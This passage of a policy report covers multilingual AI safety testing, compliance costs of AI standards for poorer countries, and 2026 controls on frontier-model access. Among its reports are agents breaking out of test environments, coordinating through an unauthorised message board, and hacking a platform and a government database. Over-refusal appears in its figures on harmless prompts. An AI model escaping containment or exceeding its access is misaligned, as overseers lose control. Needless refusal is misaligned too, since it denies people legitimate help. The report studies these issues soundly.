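On average across the languages, human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues kept the two models' results anonymous. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, but all were within roughly 10–15% of the English results.

Some results were much weaker than the averages. Resistance to jailbreaking was the worst category overall, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili only about half of at least one model's answers were acceptable. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in a single category, so a Kenyan buyer's choice of model could matter a great deal. English was not always the safest language, as both models did worse on privacy in English than in several other languages.

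The human and automated graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). It was lower in Kiswahili (below 5%) than in French (8.3%), even though more text is available in French, so the amount of available text does not fully explain how well a machine can grade answers in a language. The most common disagreement was over answers that gave a warning and then the harmful information, which the automated grader accepted because of the warning.

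Kenya's team found problems that a single score would not show. The automated grader failed to recognise one answer as a refusal even though it began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). Some answers to Kiswahili prompts were in English or just repeated the question. When one prompt asked what to do about a hacked online tax account, the model explained how to view the account's transactions. This answer was not dangerous in itself, but it would not have helped someone whose account had been hacked.

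#### Limits of the exercise

Vij and colleagues describe their results as indicative. The main results come from a single run, and most languages had few graders. In Japan, graders could see the automated grade before giving their own, which may have influenced them.

The Telugu test had more serious problems. Canada's institute ran it with one native speaker, who both corrected the machine translations and graded the answers. One model gave more than three quarters of its answers in English. Other answers were so garbled that the grader marked them harmless. Some prompts were about the private lives of people in Japan, because they had been translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu, a South Indian language.

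All the prompts came from three existing collections, by the industry consortium MLCommons, the American company Meta and a Japanese research institute. Kenya's team could therefore learn how well the models handled the dangers covered by those collections in Kiswahili, but much less about dangers specific to Kenya. Kenya took part in the grading as a member of the network, but others made most of the choices about what to test.

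The network corrected some of these faults in a third exercise, on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the members tested agents in English and eight other languages for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. They used two automated graders instead of one, translated the grading instructions as well as the prompts, and recorded more detail about the quality of the answers.

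In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice in evaluation. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* had earlier listed key practices and open questions about automated tests. Other countries can copy these methods without joining the network, but they will need their own people to decide which harms to test for.

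### How to build a local test set

One of the clearest examples is *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), which covers 12 South Asian languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers in total, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia, Tamil, Nepali and Urdu.

They first chose seven categories of harm by studying online debate in Indian languages, controversies in regional media, the legal limits on speech and earlier research. The categories include caste and gender discrimination, religious provocation and health misinformation. They then added 125 harmless prompts and 45 ambiguous ones to the harmful ones, for a total of 500. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

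A team with regional expertise wrote the prompts in English. Native speakers then translated them, with instructions to keep the intent and tone and not to soften anything harmful. Reviewers rechecked 720 of the 6,000 translations and replaced 28. At that rate, around 200 of the remaining translations would have had similar faults.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave the prompts to ten models and had another model, GPT-4o, label all 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. To check GPT-4o's labels, 18 bilingual people labelled 3,000 of the answers under matching guidelines, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The human labels and GPT-4o's had a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

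That is good enough to tell a very unsafe model from a fairly safe one, but not to certify that a model stays below a limit of, say, 1%. The differences between models were mostly large:

| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6 | 27.1 |
| Llama 4 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.6 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 8.7 | 22.7 |
| Cohere Command A | 12.9 | 8.8 |
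| GPT-4o Mini | 20.7 | 16.1 |
| Cohere Command R | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 45.5 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 49.5 | 16.0 |

A model can refuse often and still be unsafe. Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to nearly half the prompts, and in Punjabi it also refused 61.6% of the harmless ones.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also report that all 12 language versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time. Agreement can be this low even when each version usually gets the same label, because only one has to differ. If each had an independent 84% chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would agree only about 12% of the time. The inconsistency also favoured the better-resourced languages, which is more worrying. Answers in Hindi and Marathi were more often safe, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more ambiguous answers and refusals.

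The staffing is modest by the standards of AI research. If we assume that a translation takes five minutes and grading an answer takes three, the translators and graders needed about 650 hours, or four months of full-time work for one person. Difficult prompts could easily take longer, and the estimate excludes writing the prompts, managing the team and paying for the models. Finding 18 suitable people may be harder than paying them, particularly for a small language, and a country would have to repeat some of the work as models and scams change.

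Azime and colleagues used Grok 3 to write scenarios for each country and Google's software to translate the prompts. Native speakers checked the results, and three paid speakers labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe. This saved effort and made a much larger set possible. But a model can suggest only the local harms it has learned about, so it may miss a new scam that people have seen on their phones but nobody has described online. Local police, banks and consumer groups would be better sources for such harms.

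Graders also need rules that fit the local context. The grading instructions in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) include guidelines on topics sensitive among Hausa speakers in West Africa. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends that researchers who use automated graders also have people evaluate at least some answers in every language, record how they chose and paid those people, and plan for honest disagreement among them.

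### One standard, unequal protection

An international standard could protect Swahili speakers less than English speakers if regulators saw only English test results. Suppose the standard allowed no unsafe answers to the 75 prompts in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. The small Llama model would pass in English and fail in the other five languages. A regulator in Nairobi who saw only the English result would approve a product that gave unsafe answers to about one in nine of the same prompts in Swahili.

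One remedy is to require developers to test a model in every language in which they sell it. Developers have the money to run these tests and can fix the problems they find. But they would be testing their own products, and they have little commercial reason to study fraud in a small market. To protect people equally across markets, a regulator also needs its own staff to read the model's answers, question which harms the developer chose to test for, and repeat part of the test.

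No country can test AI in every language for every danger. Testing could sensibly start with the languages in which people already use AI for health advice, payments or public services. Volunteers can help find harms. In late 2024, more than 350 people from nine countries looked for biased stereotypes in four models, in English and regional languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

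A good test set can also help build safeguards. Azime and colleagues used theirs to train guard models that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. A hospital or phone company with limited hardware could run a small guard model alongside a foreign chatbot.

Rich countries also have a stake in whether safety tests hold in other languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), written for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that safety training can degrade in lower-resource languages. It covers severe misuse, such as weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks, whose effects would not stay in one country.

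### Are newer models closing the gap?

If safeguards in low-resource languages are improving with newer models, a country might do better to wait for a safer model than to train testers. Some evidence supports this view. A 2023 study found that GPT-4's safeguards failed 79% of the time in low-resource languages, while another study found a failure rate of 9.3% for a small Llama model. But the studies used different models and prompts, so the drop does not measure progress.

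*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison, testing 14 models on the same harmful prompts in four languages. An automated grader gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. On average, the models scored only about 0.03 lower in languages other than English, and a few scored slightly higher.

However, the other three languages were Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, which all have plenty of training text. The two models with perfect scores, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got them only because filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The filters do protect people who use those services, but the scores don't show how the models themselves would respond, or whether the filters would work as well in Hausa.

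The improvement is also uneven. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four languages, and the small Llama 3 8B fell from 0.61 to 0.53. Claude Haiku 4.5, another low-cost model, lost only 0.02, so a low price doesn't always mean weak safeguards. Still, a clinic that runs an old open-weight model on its own computer does not benefit from a safer model it cannot afford or install.

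Better models may widen the gap for a time. Azime and colleagues found that models that were better at recognising harmful intent often showed larger differences between English and African languages. Greater fluency could also remove the accidental protection that exists when a model doesn't understand a request. For example, a model that learns good Yoruba before it learns to refuse harmful requests in Yoruba would become more dangerous as well as more useful.

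Developers can close the gap with targeted training. Azime and colleagues substantially improved models' overall safety by training them on safe and unsafe examples in African languages. But someone has to collect those examples and have native speakers check them, and developers may not do this for languages with few paying customers unless governments or donors fund it.

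## What does a uniform standard cost a country with few regulators?

Checking whether products comply with a standard costs far more than buying its text. Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), sells the draft of the first standard for the EU's AI Act from €149.80, and any government can copy the Act itself for free. Checking compliance takes laboratories, auditors, inspectors and courts. A country with few of these must build them, pay foreigners to do the work or accept that firms may ignore the standard.

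### From a written rule to a penalty

The World Bank's *Reaching the Full Potential of Standards with Quality Infrastructure* describes the institutions that make a written standard work in practice. Suppose a health ministry wants to buy software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays:

1. A regulator or standards body writes the requirement, such as the share of real cases that the software must find, and the method for measuring it.
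2. A laboratory runs the test. It needs something reliable to measure against, which for this software means a collection of X-rays whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed.
3. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory and the certifier are competent.
4. The certifier reviews the results and issues a certificate. For less dangerous products, the maker can often declare compliance itself.
5. Inspectors check products that are already on sale, which is known as market surveillance.
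6. If a product fails, the regulator fines the seller or takes the product off the market, and a court hears any appeal.

Poorer countries can usually manage the first step, but they often lack accreditation. The World Bank notes that countries at an early stage tend to rely on foreign accreditation services. There may also be no private market for testing. In Ethiopia, a single state-owned enterprise does most of the testing and certification, and there is less than one accredited ISO auditor per million people, compared with about one per 7,000 in Germany. At the last step, weak courts can leave penalties unenforced.

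According to the World Bank, lower-income countries depend too much on revenue from testing and certification services. A standards body that relies on these fees has a reason to make more tests compulsory, even when those tests add little safety.

These findings are mostly about ordinary goods, but rich countries lack some of the same links for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, came out in December 2023. According to the policy institute CEPA, Britain's accreditation service did not accredit a certifier for it until January 2026.

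### The EU was not ready either

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used for purposes such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys.

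The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the amendment to delays in preparing technical standards, setting up national authorities and arranging conformity assessment. Legislators concluded that these delays had made compliance a heavier burden than they expected.

The missing documents are called harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they will help AI providers show that they comply with the law. If a company follows one, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without one, the company has to work out what a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" means, and then persuade a regulator that its interpretation is correct.

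The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the EU's Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it. The companion standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft open for comment in May.

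A government that copied the EU AI Act in 2025 adopted deadlines that the EU itself could not meet and rules whose technical details did not yet exist. The EU could change its timetable, but a country that had promised a donor or trading partner to follow the original one might have needed permission to do the same.

### How foreign rules arrive without a treaty

A uniform standard reaches a country with few regulators most directly through its exports. The AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Some exporting countries also require compliance under their own law. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 37/2026/ND-CP* (2026), for example, requires exporters to ensure that their goods meet the importing country's regulations.

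A small country has little power to negotiate over these rules. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* warns that African states will keep bargaining one by one with the dominant regulatory blocs unless they treat the African Union's AI strategy as a common baseline.

Procurement is another route, and the main one for ISO/IEC 42001. The standard requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. ISO does not issue certificates, so private firms do the audits under a separate 2025 standard for auditors. Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates. CEPA calls the standard AI's first global trust mark because it gives corporate customers evidence that an outsider has examined how a supplier manages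 AI.

An auditor can certify that a company has a process for handling risk without testing whether its product is safe. A hospital in Mombasa that asked a chatbot supplier for this certificate would learn nothing about how the chatbot answers in Swahili. But if large buyers start to require the certificate, a local supplier without one may lose a contract to a foreign company, even if the local product works better.

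Donors can have the same effect. A ministry that buys software with a development bank's loan generally has to follow the bank's procurement rules, so a certificate the bank accepts can become a national requirement without a vote in parliament.

The last route is to copy an existing law. A ministry with three lawyers and no AI specialists will naturally start from one, and the EU's is the best known. This saves years of drafting and makes the result familiar to foreign companies. But the ministry can copy only the text, and building the institutions the law depends on may take a long time.

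### What Vietnam and Brazil did with the European model

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the *Law on Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, by the regional law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, finds that Vietnam took many of the law's concepts from the EU's AI Act. The law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, and high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before anyone uses them.

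The institutions took longer to set up. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (May 2026) reported that it was still unclear which organisations were licensed to carry out the assessments, and that the online portal where companies were supposed to publish the results was not running. This probably did little harm at first, since the government had not yet decided which systems were high-risk.

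The list Vietnam issued in June is short. It has 46 entries, 31 of them in transport, according to Việt Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems*. The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also defines many entries narrowly. It includes an AI system that grants credit only if the system makes the final decision, no credit officer separately approves the loan, and the sum is above a threshold set by the central bank. The EU's high-risk category covers AI for credit assessment much more broadly.

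Vietnam lets companies assess most of the listed systems themselves. It requires outside certification for only a few, such as robots that treat patients without a health professional confirming each adjustment. So although Vietnam borrowed the EU's structure, it gave its regulators far less to check.

Vietnam also reduced the cost to firms. The law promises start-ups and small companies help with the cost of assessment, along with free sample documents, self-assessment tools and training. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains that companies can use equivalent international technical documents and that an assessment written for data-protection law can replace the AI risk file. Existing systems in health, education and finance have until September 2027 to comply.

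The World Bank advises countries with little capacity to start with the areas where failure does the most harm. In the 1980s, for example, India concentrated compulsory certification on critical products such as cement and compressed-gas cylinders.

A short list leaves gaps, however. The only health systems on Vietnam's list are surgical and treatment robots. It omits software that reads X-rays, although a missed case of tuberculosis can kill the patient and spread to other people. Vietnam's medical device rules still apply, and the AI law allows ministries to set stricter conditions in their own sectors. But as Tilleke & Gibbins point out, the AI law's heavier duties, such as keeping detailed records of risk management and data quality, apply only to listed systems.

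Brazil's Senate chose differently in Bill 2338/2023, the AI bill it passed in December 2024. The bill classifies AI that assists medical diagnosis as high-risk when there is a relevant risk to people's health. Companies would have to assess the effects of such systems, and existing sector regulators would enforce the rules, with the data-protection authority as coordinator. This approach covers more of the danger without requiring a large new agency. It suits Brazil, which has an experienced health regulator, better than a country where the health ministry would have to start from nothing.

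### One small firm in two markets

A hypothetical 15-person company in Hanoi makes the tuberculosis software. It sells to Vietnamese hospitals and wants to sell to German ones.

| Task | Vietnam's AI law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Classify the software itself, probably as low-risk | High-risk, because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Risk and quality | No detailed file, since the software is not on the list | Keep a risk-management file and run a quality management system |
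| Data | No specific duty for an unlisted system | Show that the data suit the patients and places where hospitals will use the software |
| Testing | No assessment under this law | Provide clinical evidence and test accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Outside review | None | An EU-approved assessor checks the documents and the quality system |
| After sale | Report serious incidents, within 72 hours if urgent | Monitor performance and report serious incidents |
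| Local presence | The firm's own office | An authorised representative in the EU |

Much of the duplicated work is within the EU. Both the medical device law and the AI Act require risk management, a quality system and incident reports. The AI Act lets a company combine the paperwork, and the July 2026 amendments also allow the Commission to limit duties under the Act where product law already gives equal protection. If German hospitals also asked for ISO/IEC 42001, the firm would pay for another audit of many of the same procedures. CEPA expects companies to adopt both the ISO standard and the European one, and thinks small vendors may struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors.

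Vietnam accepts equivalent foreign documents, so the company could reuse its European file at home. The reverse is harder, because under the AI Act an assessor outside the EU can approve products only if its country has an agreement with the EU. Without such an agreement, a laboratory in Hanoi could run the right tests and still be unable to approve the software for sale in Germany.

Some repeated tests are worth paying for. Software trained on Vietnamese patients may do worse in Germany, where tuberculosis is much rarer and the X-ray machines may be different, and German software may do worse in Vietnam for similar reasons. The waste is in making a company prove the same fact twice, such as that it keeps proper records.

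#### What it might cost

No one has measured the full cost of the AI Act for a company like this. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would have to spend €193,000–330,000 to set one up. The Commission's low figures are therefore most relevant to companies that already have such a system.

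The medical device rules may well cost more than the AI Act. Small makers of surgical instruments in Pakistan told the World Bank that complying with the EU's medical device law can cost them up to €200,000 in the first year and €30,000 in later years. These firms usually have no more than 20 employees and annual sales of €20,000–300,000. The first-year cost could therefore equal two thirds of annual sales for the largest firms and ten times annual sales for the smallest. The estimate comes from the firms' trade association, which has an interest in emphasising the burden, and costs may differ for software, but the same law would apply to the company in Hanoi.

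An audit under one voluntary farming standard costs small and medium-sized East African producers of coffee, cocoa, fruit and vegetables $2,000–15,000, according to the International Trade Centre, a joint agency of the UN and the World Trade Organization. Changing production to meet environmental and social standards costs more than $12,000 per firm on average.

No data exist for a systematic comparison of compliance costs between rich and poor countries, but the World Bank gives reasons to expect higher costs in poorer ones. Laboratory equipment is often imported, auditors may have to fly in and hire interpreters, and foreign buyers may not trust a local certificate. Some of these problems should be smaller for AI, because a company can send software to a foreign laboratory in minutes and an auditor can read many of the records remotely. Language may be a bigger problem, because the auditor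 also has to judge the system's responses to local users.

### What trade law allows

Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A country that wrote its own requirements for managing AI in medical devices might therefore have to explain why it did not start from ISO/IEC 42001. The EU, which recognised CEN-CENELEC's EN 18286 instead, could answer that the ISO standard covers general management and not the specific duties in its law.

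Under Article 12.4, other members should not expect developing countries to base their regulations or test methods on international standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs. If another government complained that Vietnam's rules were too far from an ISO standard, Vietnam could cite this article in its defence.

But Article 12.4 covers only a country's own rules, so it does not exempt the company in Hanoi from European ones. Article 12.3 requires importing countries to take account of developing countries' needs when they write and apply product rules, but this is a weak protection. Mexico relied on it in a dispute over American meat labels, and in 2011 a WTO panel rejected that part of its case.

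Article 6 may be more useful to exporters. It requires members to accept foreign test results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give assurance equivalent to their own. Accreditation counts as evidence of a laboratory's competence, but the countries that most need this article often have few accredited laboratories, which makes it hard for them to use.

Article 11 is meant to help with that by requiring members, on request, to advise developing countries and give them technical assistance with regulations, standards bodies and conformity assessment. However, most of this help is "on mutually agreed terms", the same phrase that limits technology transfer in the UN's AI resolutions. The agreement doesn't set an amount or a deadline for the help, and it doesn't let a country suspend a foreign rule until the help arrives.

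The agreement also applies only to goods, not services. X-ray software inside a scanner is part of a product, but the same software sold as an online subscription may fall under the WTO's services agreement, where the rules on technical standards are looser. As more AI reaches customers over the internet, the goods agreement's protections may cover a smaller share of it.

### When is a common standard worth the cost?

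A common standard can save a small government the work of drafting its own and give a hospital some assurance about a product it could not test itself. If the government already accepts certificates from competent foreign assessors, its few experts can check what those assessors are likely to have missed, such as performance in local languages.

Some evidence suggests that certification helps exporters, though it does not show that certification makes AI safer. According to the World Bank, countries with more certificates for ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, trade more. The link is stronger in countries that have joined international accreditation agreements, and it matters particularly for poorer countries selling to rich ones. But successful exporters may simply be more likely to get certified. A review also found only 132 articles on quality infrastructure from 1998 to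 2023, few of which used robust methods.

The case against a common standard is strongest where compliance has a high fixed cost. Microsoft can spread the price of an audit over millions of customers, while a company with 15 employees may have only three customers. At a United Nations Foundation meeting in February 2026, summarised in *Multilateral AI Diplomacy*, diplomats and experts warned that complex compliance rules could exclude small firms. If a standard drives local developers out of business, the country may have nominally safer products but fewer people who understand them.

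Regulators can be overloaded too. Suppose a country has five qualified officials who can each review ten systems a year. A law that puts 500 systems in the high-risk category would give them a ten-year queue. They could approve files without reading them, or hold up useful products for years. In some places, companies might pay to jump the queue. The World Bank warns that strict enforcement can also push firms out of the formal economy. If the list had only 40 systems, the same five officials could review them all properly within a year.

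The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asks for "interoperability, not uniformity" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The distinction is sensible if governments apply it to the right parts of a standard. Uniform test methods and document formats save nearly everyone money, because a company has to prove compliance only once. Countries have much less reason to adopt the same list of high-risk uses or the same deadlines. Vietnam's law comes fairly close to combining shared methods and formats with national lists and deadlines, but a company in Hanoi will save little money until foreign regulators accept Vietnamese results as readily as Vietnam accepts foreign ones.

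## Would controls on the most capable models shut poorer countries out?

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for control of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories, made up of 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21.

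The signatories made requests of three groups:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, help to verify compliance and bring governments together when a model crosses a "capability threshold", meaning an agreed level of dangerous ability.

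Five developing countries signed at launch: Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye. None of the least developed countries signed, and neither did the United States or China, whose companies have most of the world's AI computing power.

These requests would not deny models to poorer countries in particular. A test before release delays a model in Oslo as much as in Nairobi, and the signatories wanted more oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". But they did not say what should happen when a model fails. The developer could repair it, keep it from everyone or supply it only to customers it trusts. Poorer countries have most to fear from the last option. In 2026 an American company restricted one model to chosen organisations, and the US government forced the same company to withdraw two others. These cases give the fear of exclusion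 a real basis, but both restrictions were short and little harm has been measured.

### What developing countries said that week

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

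The delegates had new reasons to worry. The UN's scientific panel had just described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same day, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics.

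Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Council that humans must be able to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, but he worried about who would set those limits. If a few set the pace and restrictions held everyone else back, he said, a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He wanted open forums under the UN to make these decisions, not "a handful of companies or capitals". Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) quote him in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*: "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." Dar was criticizing the wider movement to slow AI development, and the Finnish and Norwegian appeal does not ask for a slowdown.

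Nigeria was much less worried about the technology itself. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice President Kashim Shettima told the Assembly on 24 September, on behalf of President Bola Tinubu. He compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people. A knife needs someone to hold it, so the comparison is less apt for agents that break out of their own tests. The full text, in Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), does not mention the appeal. Nigeria rejected a fearful way of thinking about AI but did not reject any particular safety test.

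IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) reports that India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and ways of deploying them, and warned that misuse of AI could worsen bias. India has the engineers and the market to exercise that right, but a country that cannot train a model gains little from it unless someone else supplies one to adapt.

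The Democratic Republic of the Congo objected mainly to how the rules are made. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive norms they had no adequate part in making, according to a Reuters report published by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). At the Assembly, her prime minister linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, which the country mines. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, which has no comparable resource to bargain with, argued from principle that because AI will affect every state, it needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

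Developing countries do not share one position on controls. Türkiye, which signed the appeal, also wants a UN convention on AI, while Argentina's president promised not to regulate pre-emptively. South Africa signed the appeal and then insisted Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. Malaysia's foreign minister said the Global South must not become merely "a destination for data centres", according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026).

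These demands need different remedies. A seat on a new international institution would largely meet Barbados's complaint, but it would not make models more affordable in Bangladesh. Cheap access to an American model would help Bangladesh but would not address the Congolese foreign minister's objection.

The United States offered little support for a shared institution. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal that week between the United States and China on AI incidents. The two countries may need such a deal, but it is the kind of arrangement between capitals that Dar had in mind.

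### What happened to access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, which were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers could exploit them.

Anthropic's reason was at least partly sound. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If Epoch AI is right, the restriction kept more from attackers, who need to exploit flaws, than from defenders, who mostly need to find and fix them.

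A hospital in Lusaka could benefit from the programme without using the model. If the maker of its operating system fixed a flaw, the hospital would be safer once it installed the update. But many organisations run old software that no longer gets updates, or programs that a local contractor wrote. The hospital's own patient database would be no safer unless someone with similar tools examined it.

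The restriction on this class of model did not last long. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This kind of filter treats a security researcher in Lagos the same as one in London if both ask the same thing in English, but it may misclassify requests in Hausa or Yoruba, where safeguards work less reliably.

The second restriction came on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls, laws that let a state block the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The article adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of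 GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An executive order that June had called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis finds that the result works like one. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A ministry in Accra that depends on an American model therefore has no good way to judge how likely another withdrawal is.

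The controls so far differ a great deal in whom they affect:

| Type of control | Who goes without | Case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Everyone outside the developer, until the test ends | The Finnish and Norwegian appeal |
| Release to chosen organisations | Everyone the developer did not choose | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Filter on risky requests | Anyone whose request sets off the filter | Claude Fable 5 |
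| Export control | Everyone the government's order covers | Two Anthropic models in June |

#### What users in developing countries lost

The dates of these restrictions are well documented, but their effects in developing countries are not. There seems to be no published count of the hospitals, firms or ministries in those countries that lost a service in June, and no estimate of what the interruption cost them. There is also no good public evidence on how much Project Glasswing protected systems in poorer countries.

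The likely effects varied with how people used the models. A student in Dhaka could have switched to another chatbot in minutes. A company in Nairobi that had built its customer service on one of the withdrawn models would have had to move to an older or rival one, check that it handled Swahili properly, and perhaps move back in July. For a small company, 19 days of disruption could be expensive. A German company that relied on the same model would have faced the same problem, but could more easily have afforded a second supplier.

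The June withdrawal is therefore better evidence of the danger of depending on a foreign supplier than of discrimination against poor countries. Uppsala University (2026) describes the same danger for mid-sized economies. A supplier's government may restrict their use of foreign frontier models or withhold the best capabilities, but they may fall behind economically and militarily if they avoid those models. The memo proposes that they pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build their own models. That is realistic for a group of European countries, but not yet for most of the countries that complained in New York.

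### The open-weight trade-off

A country that cannot build a frontier model can still protect itself from losing access by running an open-weight model on its own computers. An order like the one of 12 June could stop new versions from arriving, but the country could keep using the version it already had.

Local control has benefits beyond keeping records in the country. A ministry can train the model further on local languages and decide when to change versions. Its testers can also repeat a safety test on the same model a year later, whereas the developer of an online service may have changed its model by then.

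The protection is weaker if the ministry rents its computers from a foreign cloud company, which could cut off the service even though nobody can recall the model. Running a large model locally takes chips, electricity and staff, so many governments will be able to afford only a small one. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are also some months behind the leading closed ones.

The main drawback of releasing a model's weights is that the developer loses control over how people use it. The developer of a closed model can notice that an account is asking for help with thousands of fraudulent messages, close the account and quickly improve its filters. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once criminals run their own copy without its safeguards. If researchers discover a serious flaw, the developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install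 it.

A local guard model can protect patients who use a hospital's chatbot, but it cannot stop a gang elsewhere from using the same model to write scam messages in the patients' language. The country that gains most from a free model may also have the most people who are vulnerable to these scams.

Open weights alone do not make a model unsafe for ordinary users. In the *IndicSafe* tests in South Asian languages, Meta's open-weight Llama 4 gave unsafe answers much less often than OpenAI's closed GPT-4o Mini. Which model a clinic uses and how carefully it is deployed can matter more to the clinic than whether the weights are public.

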